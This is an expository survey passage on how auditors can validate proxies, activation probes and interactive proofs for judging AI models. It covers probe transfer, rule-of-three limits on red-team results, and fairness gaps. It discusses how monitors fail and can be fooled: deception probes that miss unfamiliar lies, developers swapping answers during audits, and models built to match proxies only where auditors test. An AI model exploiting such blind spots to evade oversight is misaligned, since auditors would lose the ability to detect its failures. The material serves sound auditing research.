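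For an audit across tasks, the most important feature of the method is that a pass applies only to the task tested. The table shows that one proxy did reasonably well on six datasets, but the researchers measured its fidelity separately on each. They do not report applying a pass on one task to another without a new test. In the two practical tests, they used proxies that had passed the screening but did not specify on which tasks.

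A new test on requests for help with a crime would require the target's answers to altered versions of such requests. It would also exclude every request that one model refuses and the other fulfils, which are the cases an auditor would most want to understand.

### Using a proxy to judge the target's actions

A proxy can also act as a checker, which requires it to recognise the target's mistakes but not to behave like the target. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, applied this idea to agents, which are language models that act by writing code or calling other software. They gave a small open model the agent's instructions and proposed action, then used its token probabilities to score how likely the action was to be correct.

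The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The tests covered five anonymised agents from three model families. For the three agents outside the main family, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.77 on a benchmark of tool calls, and two proxies from different companies gave nearly the same results.

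This shows that a proxy can rank tool calls by correctness even when it shares no origin with the agent. But on the same tests, the agents' own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.77, so the proxy did no better overall than asking the agent. Using a proxy had a clearer advantage on other tasks, such as difficult programming problems, where a larger open proxy scored 0.825 and the agent's stated confidence scored 0.598 in a sample of 139 solutions.

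An AUROC in this range can help an auditor decide which calls to read first, but it can't certify the calls left unread. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 200 are wrong, and the proxy's AUROC is 0.70. If the scores of correct and wrong calls follow normal curves with the same spread, reading the 500 lowest-scoring calls would catch about 145 of the errors. The other 55 would be among the 500 calls the auditor accepted without reading, an error rate of 11 per cent.

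The proxy's performance also varied widely between tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked the same open model whether one agent's actions were correct and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score.

| Task | AUROC of the proxy | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating simulated apps through code (AppWorld) | 0.894 | 0.788 |
| Ordinary tool calls (BFCL base) | 0.733 | 0.703 |
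| Nested tool calls (NESTFUL) | 0.594 | 0.620 |
| Tool calls with a required detail missing from the request | 0.517 | 0.528 |

Validating the proxy on AppWorld would not have shown an auditor that it was nearly useless when a detail was missing.

Another score uses the probability that the proxy gives to the exact values in the agent's tool call. On some tasks, wrong calls get higher probabilities than correct ones because they use more common values. Zhao and colleagues therefore determine the direction of the score from labelled examples of each kind of task, and warn against applying that direction to another kind. They do report one successful transfer, in which a scoring rule fitted on other datasets achieved an AUROC of 0.836 on held-out programming problems.

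Showing the score to the agent as it worked raised the share of completed tasks in AppWorld from 59.5 to 73.1 per cent, but showing random numbers raised it to 72.7 per cent, so the proxy's score itself contributed almost nothing. On a set of command-line tasks, where a wrong command often gives a plausible result without an error message, the real score did significantly better than random numbers. Without the random numbers as a control, both experiments would have seemed to confirm that the proxy was useful.

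Zhao and colleagues limit their claim to actions that one can judge from the request, the action and the tool descriptions. Their labels for right and wrong came from software tests and reference answers, not from judgements about harm. Similarity can also be a weakness, because a proxy that shares the target's mistakes will tend to approve them. For the programming problems, they deliberately chose a proxy from a different model family than the agent's.

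### Compressed versions of one model

The closest proxy for a large model is often a compressed version of it. Developers compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantisation) or by removing some of the weights (pruning). The compressed version costs less to run, and because it starts from the same learned features, the reasons for trusting a proxy with a common origin apply especially strongly.

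The studies above compare models that differ in size, training or origin, not a model with its own compressed version. The nearest case to that in *Surrogate Fidelity* is Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters. They had the highest agreement of all 55 pairs on BoolQ, with an r² of 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions. But if we use one release to estimate how deleting a sentence affects the other, the typical error is still 42 per cent of the error from always guessing the average effect. The equivalent figure for estimating the other release's predictions is 21 per cent.

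Equal accuracy is weak evidence that compression hasn't changed a model's behaviour, since two equally accurate models can still disagree on many questions, as in the earlier ten-question test. An auditor can also compare the original and compressed versions on unlabelled messages, because she can count the answers that changed without knowing which are right.

The number of answers that change depends on the task as well as on the compression. For a yes-or-no question, an answer can change only if compression moves the log-odds across zero. Suppose compression never moves them by more than 0.5, and the original model's log-odds are within 0.5 of zero for 3 per cent of abusive messages and 20 per cent of requests for help with a crime. Compression can then change at most 3 per cent of answers on the first task and 20 per cent on the second. The compressed model could therefore give almost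 the same answers as the original on abusive messages but differ noticeably on crime requests.

If the auditor had access to the original model's probabilities, she could calculate both percentages without running the compressed version on crime requests. But the limit of 0.5 would come from the messages she had used to compare the two versions. Compression might change the log-odds more on other inputs, for example if it removed weights that mattered mainly for crime requests.

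An auditor also has to check which version of a proxy produced each result. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used a 16-bit version of their small proxy when comparing its accuracy with the large one's, but an 8-bit version when measuring its speed. The difference between the two versions may be negligible, but finding out requires comparing their scores on the same actions.

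## Does a probe validated on one task work on another?

An auditor who has a model's weights can study its activations without a proxy model. She trains a probe on labelled messages and runs it on unlabelled ones. She would save the most work if a probe for abusive messages also detected requests for help with a crime, or if a probe trained on one model also worked on the next.

### How a probe learns and how it can fail

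A linear probe gives each representation z a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold:

$$s(z)=w\cdot z+b.$$

Training chooses w and b to fit the labelled examples. The simplest method sets w to the average vector of the positive examples minus the average vector of the negative ones. Logistic regression adjusts w gradually to lower the cross-entropy loss. A small neural network can learn a curved boundary.

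Suppose a model has two neurons and a probe is trained to detect the model's wrong answers. On the training task, wrong answers lie at (2, 0) and right answers at (0, 0). The difference between the averages points along the first neuron, so the probe uses that neuron's value as its score and flags anything above 1. The table shows what happens on three new tasks.

| Task | Wrong answers | Right answers | Scores of wrong and right answers | What the probe flags |
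|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | Only wrong answers |
| Errors lie in another direction | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | Nothing |
| First neuron records only length | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 and 2 | Only right answers |
| All activations have shifted | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | 5 and 3 | Everything |

When errors lie in another direction, the model still separates wrong answers from right ones, but it does so with its second neuron, which the probe ignores. In the next row, the first neuron recorded only the length of the answer, even on the training task, where wrong answers happened to be longer. In the last row, the probe still ranks every wrong answer above every right one, so raising the threshold to 4 would fix the probe.

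AUROC, which measures only ranking, would be 0.5, 0 and 1 on the three new tasks. It therefore cannot reveal a bad threshold.

A direction can also change only partly. If right and wrong answers form round, normally distributed clouds of equal size, and the probe's direction is at an angle θ to the best one, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\big(\cos\theta\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{best}})\big),$$

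where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an angle of 60°, a probe that could have reached 0.88 reaches only 0.72.

### Correctness probes on two sets of mathematics problems

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, trained probes to detect errors made by three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models solved school maths problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH. Each model then read its own solution and judged whether it was correct. Just before the verdict, the researchers recorded the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They selected the 32 heads that best separated right from wrong solutions in the training data. The probes were small neural networks trained on those heads' outputs, using about 7,000 labelled solutions for each model and dataset.

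They compared the probe with the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes", a score that needs no labelled examples. When they trained and tested the probe on problems from the same dataset, reviewing the 5 per cent of answers that scored lowest caught more errors with the probe's scores than with the model's probability in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. They then tested each probe on the other dataset. The figures below are AUROCs.

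| Model | Tested on | Probe from same dataset | Probe from other dataset | Model's own "yes" | Shallow features from other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.873 | 0.711 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.822 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.848 | 0.772 |
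| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.696 | 0.771 |

Moving a probe from MATH to GSM8K cost 0.040 to 0.071, while moving one from GSM8K to MATH cost 0.106 to 0.270.

The last column shows results for a detector that used only seven surface features of the written solution, such as its length and number of digits. Its score fell by at most 0.030 when it was transferred to another dataset. It was always weaker than a probe trained and tested on the same dataset, but on MATH it beat the transferred probes for Qwen and Llama.

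Length and layout therefore indicated errors in much the same way on both datasets, so a probe that relied on them should have transferred well. Gulati and Wunder also trained probes after removing everything in the activations that the seven features could predict linearly. These probes did even worse when moved from GSM8K to MATH, and Llama's fell to 0.448, which is below chance. But the removal used a relation between features and activations that the researchers fitted on GSM8K. If that relation differs on MATH, the removal itself could have lowered the scores.

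The probes may also have learned a feature that nobody measured, such as the model's confidence in its answer. In the training data, confidence usually tracks whether the answer is correct. A probe that learned confidence would miss the errors that the model makes with high confidence.

The experiment can't show that the change of problems caused the losses, because the model settings changed too. The models ran with 16-bit weights and a 2,048-token limit on GSM8K, and with 8-bit weights and a 4,096-token limit on MATH. In a milder test that only changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, AUROC changed by at most 0.029. That test used 100 problem templates, so each estimate is uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

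A threshold that works on one dataset can fail on another even if the probe works equally well on both. Llama got 17.8 per cent of the GSM8K problems wrong and 49.4 per cent of the MATH problems. Suppose a threshold flags 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones on each dataset. If an auditor accepted every unflagged answer, 12 per cent of the accepted GSM8K answers would be wrong, compared with 38 per cent of the accepted MATH answers.

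Gulati and Wunder advise revalidating such a probe on labelled answers whenever the model, the data or the generation settings change. If that is impossible, they suggest using the model's own "yes" probability, which beat the transferred probe in five of the six cases.

### Five kinds of probe on four benchmarks

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral, three larger models that reason in writing before they answer. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). They trained each probe on 256 responses from one benchmark, used another 256 to choose its settings, and applied it unchanged to the other three. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the three models.

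| Kind of probe | Same benchmark | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.754–0.810 | 0.616–0.659 |
| Small neural network | 0.774–0.818 | 0.597–0.660 |
| Larger neural network | 0.754–0.812 | 0.619–0.691 |
| Difference between averages | 0.700–0.773 | 0.686–0.731 |
| Contrast between honest and dishonest instructions | 0.652–0.739 | 0.547–0.701 |

The probe based on the difference between averages did worse than logistic regression or the neural networks on the original benchmark, but better on the others. The more flexible probes had thousands of activations as inputs and only 256 examples, so they probably fitted details that were associated with errors only on the original benchmark.

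Wrong answers came with longer reasoning than correct ones on all four benchmarks, but the median length was anywhere from 1.33 to 4.79 times as long. Length alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.686, which fell to 0.524 in comparisons between responses of similar length. Because the length gap varies, a probe that relied on length would work better on some benchmarks than on others.

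The two neural networks trained on TriviaQA with Gemma 4 failed most completely. Both scored about 0.80 on TriviaQA and exactly 0.500 on each of the other benchmarks. They probably gave every response on those benchmarks the same score, which can happen when new activations lie outside the range a network responds to.

These results also weaken the case for using the model's own verdict as a fallback, so an auditor would need to test that too. Braun, Loose and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability of that verdict as a score. The AUROCs were only 0.531, 0.624 and 0.545, compared with 0.696 to 0.873 for the "yes" probability in the mathematics study. The models in the newer test had only their final answer to judge, not the whole solution, which may explain part of the difference.

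Braun, Loose and colleagues propose a score that needs no labelled answers. It measures how closely the model's activations align with directions derived from words for doubt and certainty, then multiplies the result by the model's average uncertainty about the next token. This score performed about as well as the transferred difference between averages on Gemma 4 (0.732 against 0.731), better on Qwen3.5 (0.743 against 0.687) and worse on Magistral (0.657 against 0.686).

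### Moving a probe to another model

A probe trained on one model normally doesn't work on another, because its weights refer to particular neurons. Bakker and Louizos (2026) confirmed this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Although the two models have the same width and depth, ordinary probes trained on one did no better than chance on the other.

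Their solution builds on relative representations, which Moschella and others introduced in 2023. One chooses k inputs as anchors and runs them through both models. Each new input x is then described by the angles between its vector and those of the anchors:

$$r(x)=\big[\angle(h(x),h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \angle(h(x),h(a_k))\big].$$

The list has k numbers whatever the size of the model, and each number refers to the same anchor in both models. For example, if the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a new input at (3, 1) makes angles of about 18° and 72° with them. If a second model's space is the same but rotated by 90°, the input moves to (−1, 3), but the anchors rotate with it, so both angles stay the same.

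Some differences between models still change the angles. If the second model stretched its second axis tenfold, as model B did in the first section, the angles would become 73° and 17°, nearly the reverse of what the probe had learned.

Bakker and Louizos join the vectors from all of a model's layers before computing the angles, so they don't have to decide which layers correspond. They used 300 anchors for most tasks and 600 for safety. The method needs no labels from the target model, but it needs the target's activations, so an auditor with only API access can't use it.

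The researchers tested probes on three kinds of task. In the trivia tasks, the probe predicted the correct option from the activations just before the model answered. In the safety tasks, it predicted whether another model, Llama Guard, would label a response unsafe. In the online MATH task, it predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the finished solution would be correct. The researchers chose which model's probe to transfer by testing the candidates on other labelled models, never on the target.

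| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.855 | 0.841 | 0.769 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Online MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

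Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes kept at least 85 per cent of the same-model advantage over chance when averaged for each kind of task, but only 59 per cent on TruthfulQA with two options. On online MATH, the transferred probes scored only 0.038 below anchored probes trained on the target and matched ordinary probes trained on it.

Most of the TruthfulQA loss came from Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate model on that dataset. Its own probe worked well, but every probe from another model performed near chance on it, possibly because the transferred probes had partly learned which option a model was about to choose. An accurate model usually chooses the correct option, so the choice and the correct answer are hard to tell apart in training. Probes trained to predict the choice itself transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.983 to 0.999. Across the trivia tasks, probes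 for the correct option also transferred better to more accurate models.

A probe that detected only the model's choice would have an AUROC roughly equal to the model's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, average accuracy was 69 per cent, close to the transferred probes' AUROC of 0.731. On MMLU, average accuracy was 87 per cent, well below the probes' AUROC of 0.962, so the probes must have detected something more on that task, perhaps the model's confidence.

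Probe transfer between models can succeed on one task and fail on another. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the original groups, probes transferred from other models predicted the correct trivia option with an average AUROC of 0.944, but reached only 0.524 on online MATH. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.785 on online MATH, so the information was present but the transferred probes did not detect it.

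The safety results for new models are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Only 1.0 to 4.8 per cent of the models' responses to BeaverTails prompts were unsafe, or two to ten responses in a test set of 200.

### Why transfer can work better in one direction

The theory of finer and coarser tasks concerns two questions about the same input, but the probes above were mostly tested on one question, such as whether an answer is wrong, across two different sets of inputs. Whether a model solves a GSM8K problem doesn't determine whether it solves a MATH problem, so neither task is coarser, and the theory doesn't predict in which direction a probe should transfer.

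Differences in the data better explain the asymmetry between GSM8K and MATH. The GSM8K training data contained roughly 370 to 800 wrong answers, depending on the model, while the MATH data contained about 1,300 to 2,100. MATH also covers five levels of difficulty, which may help a probe trained on it work on easier problems in other datasets. For Gemma 3, the apparent asymmetry comes entirely from the baselines. Its transferred probes scored 0.808 in both directions, but the probe trained and tested on MATH scored higher than the one trained and tested on GSM8K, so the loss on MATH was larger.

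Safety probes show a similar pattern when both the model and the dataset change. Transfer from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat reached 0.651, against 0.796 in the other direction. Bakker and Louizos found that the real conversations in Toxic-chat lay further from the BeaverTails anchors than other BeaverTails prompts did, so the anchors covered those conversations poorly. BeaverTails also had fewer unsafe examples for most models. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 22 of the 600 training prompts were unsafe, compared with 58 in Toxic-chat.

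Differences between models can also make transfer asymmetric. On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of the large model's own probe. Transfer from large to small was near chance, partly because the small model holds less usable information about the right option. Even its own probe scored only 0.682, and the remaining drop to about 0.5 must come from a mismatch between the two models.

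Difficulty and the number of errors don't explain every case. The next table shows results for the logistic regression probes of Braun, Loose and colleagues on two benchmarks. The figures in brackets come from comparing only responses of similar length.

| Model | MMLU-Pro to Omni-MATH | Omni-MATH to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.695 (0.625) | 0.705 (0.718) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.531 (0.622) | 0.837 (0.751) |
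| Magistral | 0.827 (0.722) | 0.680 (0.684) |

Probes transfer better in one direction between the two benchmarks for Qwen3.5 and in the opposite direction for Magistral, so a fixed relation between the benchmarks can't explain the asymmetry. Difficulty can't explain Qwen3.5's gap either, because the model answered 87 per cent of questions correctly on both benchmarks. Magistral made more errors on Omni-MATH, but the probe trained there transferred worse, which is the opposite of the pattern for GSM8K and MATH. Comparing responses of similar length shrinks the gap in both models, so length accounts for some of the asymmetry.

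Chance may explain some of the rest. The transfer results come from a single random seed, and 256 responses from Qwen3.5 would contain only about 33 wrong answers on either benchmark. Even so, a probe trained on exam questions barely beat chance on olympiad problems in Qwen3.5, where an auditor who saw the Magistral result might have expected it to work.

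## What must an audit show before it relies on a proxy?

When an auditor uses a proxy to judge a target model, her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The proxy and the target behave alike on task A.
2. If they behave alike on task A, they also behave alike on task B.
3. The proxy behaves acceptably on task B.
4. Therefore the target behaves acceptably on task B.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and she can put numbers to it. Let F be a model's failure rate on task B, meaning the share of inputs to which it gives an unacceptable answer. Let D_B be the two models' disagreement rate on the same inputs. The target can fail on an input only if the proxy fails on it too or the two answers differ, so

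$$F_{\text{target}}\le F_{\text{proxy}}+D_B.$$

Disagreement on task A doesn't appear in this formula. However small it is, the auditor can't use it in place of D_B without a reason to think it limits D_B.

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Can she get it without testing the target on B? |
|---|---|---|
| The models are alike on A | Both models' answers to the same inputs, from the versions and prompts in real use | Yes |
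| Being alike on A makes them alike on B | Proof that the answer to A fixes the answer to B in the same way in both models, or a direct comparison on B | Only if such a proof exists |
| The proxy is acceptable on B | Enough independent trials, with reliable verdicts | Yes |

Auditors usually have to assume that a proxy whose representations resemble the target's on task A will also behave like the target on task B. The most direct evidence for this is a comparison of the two models on B, but an auditor who could easily get the target's answers on B might not need a proxy.

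### An audit of medical advice

Suppose the target is a private model that answers health questions from the public, and the proxy is an open model. The auditor asks both to sort 2,000 messages by topic, such as medicine, law or cooking, and they agree on 98 per cent. She then sends 1,000 medical questions to the proxy, and doctors judge three of its replies harmful. She concludes that the target gives harmful advice about 0.3 per cent of the time.

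Both measurements may be sound, but they don't support a conclusion about advice, because the topic of a question doesn't determine what advice a model gives. Both models can label "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" as medicine, even if the proxy's answer includes a warning that the combination can cause serious bleeding and the target's answer describes it as safe. Even perfect agreement on topics is compatible with a target that answers every medical question harmfully.

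She can repair the argument by comparing the models on a task that determines harm. Suppose the doctors judge a reply only by the treatment it recommends. Two models that recommend the same treatment for the same question then get the same verdict, so the recommendation is the finer task and harm the coarser one. She picks 600 of the 1,000 questions at random and sends them to the target. Its recommendation differs from the proxy's on 36 of them, or 6 per cent.

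With these figures, the formula gives an upper limit of about 6.3 per cent on the target's failure rate, which is too loose to be much use. The doctors can tighten it by reading the 36 replies where the target differed from the proxy. If they find four of them harmful, and one of the 564 shared recommendations was also harmful, the target failed on 5 questions out of 600. That is 0.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1.7 per cent, compared with the 0.3 per cent she first inferred.

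This repair requires the target's answers on task B, as does the screening Liu and colleagues use before trusting a proxy's explanations. If the doctors had not already judged the proxy's replies, having them judge the target's 600 replies directly would be less work. The proxy saves work when the auditor has to check many targets or many versions of one target. If ten versions each differed from the proxy on 36 questions, the doctors would read 960 replies (600 from the proxy and 36 from each version) instead of 6,000.

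The premise about the proxy's own behaviour can also be false if the auditor judges replies by a crude rule. For example, if the auditor counts every reply containing the words "see a doctor" as safe, a reply with those words could pass even if it recommends a dangerous dose.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, give an example of how such rules mislead. They computed a score from the first 50 characters of models' answers to factual questions and compared it with an easily computed proxy label, which recorded whether the correct answer's wording appeared in those 50 characters. The score's AUROC was 0.184 higher against this label than against actual correctness, which it predicted no better than chance. When the score and the label both used at least 120 characters, the gap was at most 0.045. Weon and Kang found an even larger gap for refusals,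 but that result did not hold when they checked the labels' reliability. They recommend that anyone who reports agreement with a proxy label also report agreement with the property it stands for.

### What a test with no failures shows

Harmful advice may be so rare that a test finds none. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

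$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful replies. The next table shows what an auditor could conclude from a test with no failures, and how often a model that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass such a test.

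| Collection | Prompts | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of no failures at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| Largest collection reviewed | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| Size needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.10% | 5% |

A model with this failure rate would therefore have an almost three in four chance of passing StrongREJECT without a failure. If it answered a million questions a week, it would give about 1,000 harmful replies each week.

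Average agreement is easier to estimate but much less informative about rare failures. With 2,000 messages, the auditor can estimate an agreement rate of 98 per cent to within about 0.6 percentage points. But a target that gives harmful advice once in 1,000 replies could agree 99.9 per cent of the time with a proxy that never does. To rule out that failure rate through agreement alone, the auditor would need about 3,000 replies that all match. Doctors could test the target directly with the same 3,000 replies.

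The rule of three also requires independent trials. Suppose an auditor asks 20 questions 30 times each and sees no harmful replies. If each question either always or never leads to harm, she has 20 trials rather than 600, and the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is 14 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in how developers report results of zero or nearly zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, so neither number can simply be used as n. A reported rate of "0%" is even harder to interpret without a count, since it could mean 0 failures in 50 trials or, after rounding, 4 in 1,000.

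The limit covers only questions drawn at random from the auditor's source, so someone who searches for questions that make the model fail may also find failures more often than the limit suggests.

### Equal scores on average, different gaps between groups

Average agreement can also hide differences in how a model treats groups of people. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, audited a model that scores online comments for toxicity. They measured fairness as the difference between the model's AUROC for separating toxic from harmless comments about one group and its AUROC for comments about another. They had corrupted some of the model's training labels to create a known gap of about 0.14.

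After a few hundred queries to the target, a small proxy trained to imitate its scores closely matched both those scores and the target's overall ranking of comments. But the proxy needed about 500 to 750 queries to accurately estimate the gap between groups in the target's ranking accuracy. With fewer queries, it often showed which group the target ranked less accurately, but its estimate of the gap's size was far off.

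A proxy's scores can be close to the target's even when its AUROC gap between groups is very different. Suppose the target gives a toxic comment about one group a score of 0.51 and a harmless one 0.49, while the proxy gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Each proxy score is off by only 0.02, but the AUROC for this pair falls from 1 to 0. If both models perfectly separate toxic from harmless comments about the other group, the target has no AUROC gap between the groups and the proxy has the largest gap possible.

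In their main method, Hartmann and colleagues therefore used proxies differently, training two in each round to match every score they had already obtained from the target to within 0.01. They trained one to have the largest possible gap between groups and the other to have the smallest, so the target's true gap should lie between the two. They then sent the target the comments on which the proxies differed most. The average error fell below 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 when they sampled comments at random within each group.

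A proxy can be good enough to choose useful queries for the target and still be too poor to support a guarantee about it. Hartmann and colleagues repeated the audit with GPT-4.1-mini, which judged people's occupations from short biographies. The method again needed fewer queries than random sampling, 340 instead of 1,748. But the interval between the two proxies contained the true gap between men and women only 33 to 37 per cent of the time, depending on how the method chose its queries, compared with 95 to 99.9 per cent for the toxicity model. They attribute the difference to a mismatch between GPT-4.1-mini and their much smaller proxies. The intervals missed by only about 0.01 on average, but the true gap was itself only 0.02 to 0.045.

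### Which questions reveal a difference

An auditor who finds that two models agree also needs to know whether her questions could have revealed a difference. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) study this problem for models that outsiders can only query. They start with a collection of models, some with a property such as training on sensitive data and some without it, and use differences between the models' answers to classify a new model.

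For a question q, they write the squared distance between two models' answers as

$$d_q^2(f,f')=\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(f,f').$$

Each ℓ is one way models can differ. The term φ measures how much models f and f′ differ in that way, and α measures how strongly the question reveals that difference. A question is orthogonal to the task if every α is zero, while signal questions reveal the differences that matter.

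If the auditor picks m questions at random, the probability that even the best classifier does no better than chance is at most

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\rho_\ell^{\,m}+\gamma(n).$$

Here ρ is the share of questions for which α is zero, and γ(n) shrinks as the number n of models with known properties grows. The first term falls exponentially with the number of questions, but slowly if ρ is close to 1. Suppose two medical models differ only in their advice about combining drugs, and 1 per cent of the questions concern such combinations. Ten random questions would miss the difference 90 per cent of the time, and she would need 299 to reduce that to 5 per cent, by the same calculation as the rule of three. If she only asked the models to sort messages by topic, ρ could be 1, and no number of messages would reveal the difference.

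In an experiment close to the medical example, Helm and colleagues set up 100 versions of a Mistral model and told half of them, in one added sentence, to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. Questions that asked for recommendations identified these versions more accurately than factual questions did. Factual questions still did better than chance, so truly orthogonal questions may be rare in practice.

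Helm and colleagues could also use the models' answers alone to estimate which questions carried signal. In a test of whether models had access to restricted company documents, ten questions chosen this way reduced classification errors almost to zero, while about 20 of the rejected questions left errors above 10 per cent. However, their sorting agreed only weakly with the intended split between signal and orthogonal questions, scoring 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also needed about 80 models with known properties, which an auditor may not have.

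A simpler check uses only one extra model, a copy of the proxy instructed to give harmful medical advice. The auditor compares this copy with the original on topic classification. If the two agree on 98 per cent of messages, the target's 98 per cent agreement with the proxy is no evidence that the target's advice is safe. Even a good set of questions can fail, because a developer can build a model that matches the proxy only where the developer expects auditors to test.

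### Testing the target directly

An auditor who tests the target directly doesn't need to argue from task A to task B. If she sends 3,000 random medical questions to the target and the doctors find no harmful replies, the 0.1 per cent limit applies to the target itself, for that version and that source of questions. How much more she can learn depends on her access to the model, how much data she can collect and her computing power.

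In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied access, from a model's final answers to its internal activations; data, measured by the number of queries; and computing power, measured by the size of the auditing network.

| Audit | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
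| Estimating a gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and computing power |
| Detecting answers that the developer had swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | Access |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

Greater access reduced the average error in estimating the gap between groups by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. A rate of harmful medical advice is also an average over answers, which suggests that the auditor would gain more from asking extra questions than from seeing the target's activations.

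An auditor would need more access if she suspected the developer was tampering with the test. In the second audit, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not detect this, with an AUROC of about 0.50 however many queries she made. Access to the scores behind the answers raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06.

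For lies, access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added at most 0.01. With 100 transcripts and access to this layer, the auditing network reached 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. But it was trained on models told to deceive. With full access and all the data, its AUROC fell from 0.99 on that kind of lie to 0.67 on other kinds. This is another reason to revalidate a probe on each new task.

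These results can help an auditor decide what to ask a company for, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular audit. The classifiers in the first two experiments had only five input features. Goyal and colleagues also plot the best of 64 runs on the test data for each combination of resources, so the plotted results look better than those of a single audit would.

### Proofs of claims about a model

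Direct testing is expensive when doctors have to read every reply. An interactive proof moves most of that work to the model's owner, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the owner. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) design such proofs for claims about averages, including accuracy, fairness and the rate of harmful replies.

In the simplest version, the owner fixes the model, claims a harm rate, and agrees with the auditor on how to judge replies. The auditor then chooses a random set of questions. The owner runs the model on all of them and sends back a verdict on each reply. The auditor checks that the verdicts average to the claimed rate, then evaluates a small random selection herself.

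To lower the average by one percentage point, the owner would have to falsify at least 1 per cent of the verdicts. The probability that 300 random checks all miss the false verdicts is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. In general, if g is the gap between the error the auditor must tolerate in a claim and the error she must catch, the owner needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g. Ignoring constant factors, a gap of one percentage point requires about 10,000 evaluations from the owner and 100 from the auditor. For a gap of 0.1 percentage points, which rare harms may require, the figures rise to a million and 1,000.

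The auditor saves less work when the questions have to come from real users. She has to collect about 1/g² fresh questions herself, although she still evaluates only about 1/g replies. Couteau and colleagues prove that no interactive proof can avoid this requirement when the rate is well away from 0 and 1. If a public computer program generates the questions, she needs only about 1/g of them. A lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model can determine the questions, so many auditors can check the same evaluation.

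Disagreement between judges is a serious obstacle when auditing medical advice. The proof works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement between the owner's judges and the auditor's. If the two sets of doctors disagree on 1 per cent of replies, g must exceed two percentage points, which is far too coarse to certify a harm rate of 0.1 per cent.

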